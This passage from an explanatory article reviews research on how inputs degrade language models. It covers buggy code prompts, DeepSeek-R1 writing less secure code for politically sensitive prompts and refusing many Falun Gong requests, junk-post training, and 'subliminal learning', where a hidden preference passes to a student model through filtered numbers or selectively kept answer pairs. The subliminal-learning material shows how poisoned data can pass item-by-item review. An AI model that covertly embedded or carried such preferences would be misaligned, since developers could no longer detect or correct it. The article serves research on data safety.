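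In a later test, models had to finish a program that already contained a potential bug, meaning code that gives the wrong result unless the rest of the program compensates for it. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), four small models completed 41% to 55% of programs correctly when the first part was sound and 0.5% to 3.1% when it contained a potential bug. With only the description and no existing code, they solved 3.9% to 9.3%, so they would have done better to discard the flawed beginning and start again than to continue it.

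The researchers suspect that this failure occurred because the models overlooked the small change and continued as if the code were normal, or because their training data contained few examples of good code that works around such a problem. Neither explanation involves imitating a careless author, which is the likely cause of the failure in Codex.

These results come from models that are several years old. Codex was not trained on preferences, which Chen and colleagues listed as a possible remedy, and many current coding tools can run a program and detect that it fails. Either change could weaken the tendency to imitate, so the Codex result is poor evidence about current coding assistants.

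*Model See, Model Do?* (2026) provides newer evidence, though it concerns code in the models' training data, not in the prompt. Overall, the training data contained fewer bugs than fixes, but the models generated the buggy version much more often than the fixed one. This tendency was strongest when the training data contained only the buggy version. However, when the researchers compared the least probable token in each version, the models consistently favoured the fix. The models' probabilities therefore contained some information favouring the correct code, but it did not determine what they wrote.

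### Irrelevant words and insecure code

A prompt can apparently lower the quality of the code a model writes without containing any bad code. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. The researchers gave it 50 programming tasks on subjects such as databases and cryptography. They began with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant that generates code" and added phrases such as "for a financial institution" or "based in Taiwan". None of these phrases changed what the program had to do.

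When the instruction had no added phrase, 19% of the model's programs had security vulnerabilities. When it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe ones. This is an increase of about 8 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

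Some of the increase for Tibet could be luck. CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations of phrases and collected 250 answers for each, five for each of 50 tasks. If the true rate was 19% whatever the phrases, the highest of the 121 results would typically be about 25%. CrowdStrike writes "up to 50%" in the report's summary, which suggests that the Tibetan example was one of the highest. Luck is less likely to explain significant results on several subjects that are all sensitive in China.

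The scoring is another weakness. A judge model rated the security of each program. In a sample of 85 answers that a person had also rated, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. CrowdStrike does not say whether the judge's input included the political phrases. If it did, they might have affected the ratings too.

CrowdStrike suggests that training to follow Chinese political rules may have taught the model to associate these words with something negative, but says it lacks the information to establish the cause. DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, in some cases after planning the program in detail. These refusals show that the model is sensitive to the subject, but they don't explain the security flaws. The added places were the United States, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Tibet. A control system in Tibet is also an unusual request, so testing a remote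 region with no political dispute would help to show whether politics is responsible.

CrowdStrike sells computer security products, so it has a commercial interest in reporting a danger. It published the added phrases but not the full list of tasks, so another team could repeat the design but not the exact test. A replication that used conventional security software instead of a judge model would be more convincing.

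The company also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training one of Meta's Llama models on R1's answers. The smaller model often showed the same biases more strongly, which suggests that biases can pass from one model to another through training text.

### Short, popular posts as training text

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained four small models on posts from Twitter, now X, to test whether trivial text damages a model that learns from it. They defined junk in two ways. The first was based on length and engagement. Junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, while control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. The second was based on content. GPT-4o-mini labelled posts as junk if they were, for example, sensational, misleading or superficial, and its labels agreed with human raters' 76%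 of the time.

The junk and control sets for engagement each contained about 1.22 million tokens, which is tiny compared with the trillions in a model's original training. The researchers then trained both these models and the original ones on the same 5,000 examples of following instructions, so that the comparison would be fair. The table shows the percentage of ARC-Challenge science questions each model answered correctly when asked to reason step by step.

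| Model | No posts | Engagement: control | Engagement: junk | Content: control | Content: junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.1 | 88.0 | 83.5 | 88.6 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 43.3 | 38.1 | 31.4 | 41.3 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.9 | 90.3 | 86.4 | 90.4 | 89.7 |

The fall from 72.1% to 57.2% in the paper's summary comes from the most sensitive of the four models. Engagement junk (short, popular posts) lowered the other three models' scores by 4 to 7 points. Content junk (posts that were junk in the ordinary sense) lowered them by less than 3, so it did less harm.

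The share of junk also mattered. When engagement junk made up 20% of the posts, Llama 3 scored less than a point below the control. The gap was about 3 points at 50% junk and 8 points at 80%. With content junk, the model did no worse than the control until the posts were all junk. These results are reassuring for developers, who normally mix posts with many other kinds of text.

Much of the damage seems to come from a new tendency to answer without reasoning first. After training on engagement junk, Llama 3 skipped the reasoning in 84% of its wrong answers, even though the prompt asked for it. When the prompt didn't ask for reasoning, the model's accuracy was only 4.6 points below the control's, compared with 14.9 points when it did. Training on posts of fewer than 30 tokens may well have led the model to give short answers.

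Length can't be the whole explanation, though. The gap in reasoning between junk and control was 10 points when Xing and colleagues selected posts by length alone, and 16.6 when they selected by popularity alone. They also found that vocabulary was about equally varied in junk and control posts, so repetitive language was not the cause. It is still unclear why popular posts do more harm.

Further training repaired only part of the damage. The researchers trained Llama 3 on either up to 50,000 examples of following instructions, with nearly five times as many tokens as the junk, or up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text. Its best reasoning score was still 17.3 points below the original model's, compared with 20 points below before the repair. The control posts had caused about 5 points of that loss, so the junk did not cause all of it. The model recovered more on tests of finding information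 in long texts, where the gap shrank from about 23 points to 9.

When the model criticised and revised its own answers, it made more mistakes than before. After six rounds of criticism from GPT-4o-mini, it skipped its reasoning about as rarely as the original model did. But that criticism also corrected facts and logic, so the improvement doesn't prove that the model's own ability was intact.

### A preference hidden in numbers

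Training text can also affect a model without looking bad. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pass a preference to another through text that seems unrelated to that preference. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same procedure.

The researchers gave a "teacher" model an instruction that began "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." and then asked it to continue lists such as "378, 232, 489, 550". Software discarded any reply that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators. The researchers then trained a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. When they asked the student about its favourite animal, it sometimes gave answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

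The strength of the effect depends heavily on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. A student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when training could change all of its parameters, and 87% of the time with the most restrictive form of a method called LoRA. The researchers chose the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer for each method, so both figures are best cases.

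LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 parameters, LoRA at its lowest setting, rank 1, describes the correction with 2,000 numbers instead of a million. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and absent when training could change every parameter, so they called the effect an artefact of LoRA.

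Later results contradict this. Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found that the lowest ranks transferred the preference best. Unrestricted training also transferred it if the student had far more data. They suggest that restrictions push the student towards simple solutions. For a student with few ways to change, acquiring the cat-lover's preference may be the easiest way to reproduce a cat-lover's numbers, whereas a student with more freedom can learn the number patterns separately. The effect is still fragile. Nief and colleagues could not transfer a preference for dolphins and found no transfer at all with Llama 3.1.

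*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a geometric reason why unrelated data can have this effect. Imagine each model as a point whose coordinates are its parameters. The teacher lies at a distance ε from the original model, in a direction d. Training on the teacher's numbers moves the student from the original model by a small step u. Its squared distance from the teacher then changes by

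|u|² − 2ε(u · d),

where u · d measures how far the step goes in the teacher's direction. Suppose the teacher is one unit away along the first coordinate and the student moves by (0.1, 0.2). The change is 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.15, so the student is now closer to the teacher, even though most of its movement was in another direction. If part of what makes the teacher's numbers distinctive comes from the same parameters as its love of cats, learning the numbers can bring some of that love with it. The argument assumes that someone created the teacher by changing its parameters. It covers a teacher with only an added instruction if the instruction has a similar effect to such a change.

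This also suggests why the two models should be related. In an unrelated model, the same parameters have different functions, so training it to copy the numbers shouldn't be expected to change how it responds to cats. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the two models must therefore start from the same parameters, and Cloud and colleagues had also concluded that transfer through numbers requires a shared base model.

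Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that this requirement is too strict. They tested small models that differed in their starting parameters, the order of their training text, or their whole design. As controls, they trained students on numbers from a model with no added preference. The table shows how often a student gave the target animal a higher probability than every control did, and the typical gain in those cases.

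| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different text order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same text order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different design (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

All of these shares are above chance. The last column leaves out the less successful runs, so it overstates the typical effect. Transfer between unrelated models is therefore possible but usually very weak, and the main concern for developers is data from a model closely related to the one being trained.

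### Learned shortcuts

Some features of training text affect how much a model learns from the rest of it. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* describes one such feature, a tag that marks text as reliable. A false statement in the training data could do more damage with that tag than without it.

Developers could use the same tendency to get better code. Chen and colleagues suggested labelling training code by quality and then putting the "high quality" label in the prompt. In the example of the careful and careless programmers, this label would make the careful programmer more probable before the model had read any code. The method depends on accurate labels, and anyone who managed to put the "high quality" label on bad code could exploit it.

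Models may also use grammar as a shortcut. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) is about false associations between a sentence's grammatical pattern and its subject area. Suppose that nearly every training question of the form "Where is X located?" has a country as its answer. A model could learn to name a country whenever this pattern appears, whatever X is. Its answers would look like understanding until someone asked, "Where is the liver located?"

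A model can learn either shortcut from training text that is true and well written. Even if every question about a country in the training data had a correct answer, the model could still learn the wrong rule from those examples.

### Which bad input a reader could notice

Some bad input is obvious to anyone who reads it. The bixonimania preprint contained a statement that it was made up, and most people can recognise a sensational post. A subtle bug is harder to see, but running the program on a few well-chosen cases, such as Earth and Mercury, will often reveal it. But the bugs in *Model See, Model Do?* had already got past software tests and perhaps human review.

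In other cases, the reader can see the relevant feature but normally has no reason to object to it, as with the phrase "based in Tibet" in a programming request. A post's popularity is not part of its text, and in the Twitter data it was largely separate from the quality of the content, so a filter that judged only the writing would keep many of the popular posts that did harm.

Reading the number lists would reveal nothing about cats, but a statistical comparison might show that something was wrong. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that occurred with the same frequencies. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. In the Pythia models, then, much of the signal was in how often each number appeared. Someone with access to the unaltered model could compare its frequencies with those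 in the data, though a difference would not show which preference the data carried.

The same effect can occur with ordinary sentences. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment in which a teacher model with a preference, such as a love of the United Kingdom, answered everyday requests. Rules and a judge model removed any answer that referred to the subject, even subtly. The preference still passed to student models, including those from other model families. Later work found that people and judge models could often identify traces of the preference that the filter had missed.

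Even choosing among existing answers can transfer a preference. In another method that Feng and colleagues describe, the researchers start with pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. They calculate how much more the teacher favours the preferred answer when it has the biasing instruction:

w = (log-probability gap with the instruction) − (gap without it).

If the gap is 5 with the instruction and 3 without it, w is 2. The researchers keep the pairs with the highest values and train the student on them. Each pair comes from an ordinary dataset and may be sensible on its own. The bias lies in which pairs they kept, so someone who checked the selected pairs one by one could approve them all.

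A developer needs to know which model produced or selected data like this. Testing the trained model also helps, but the test has to match the training conditions. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, using Qwen's standard system prompt (the instruction that precedes a conversation). When tested with the same system prompt, the student mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers about animals. With an empty system prompt, it did so in about 13%, not far above the 9% for a model not trained on the numbers.
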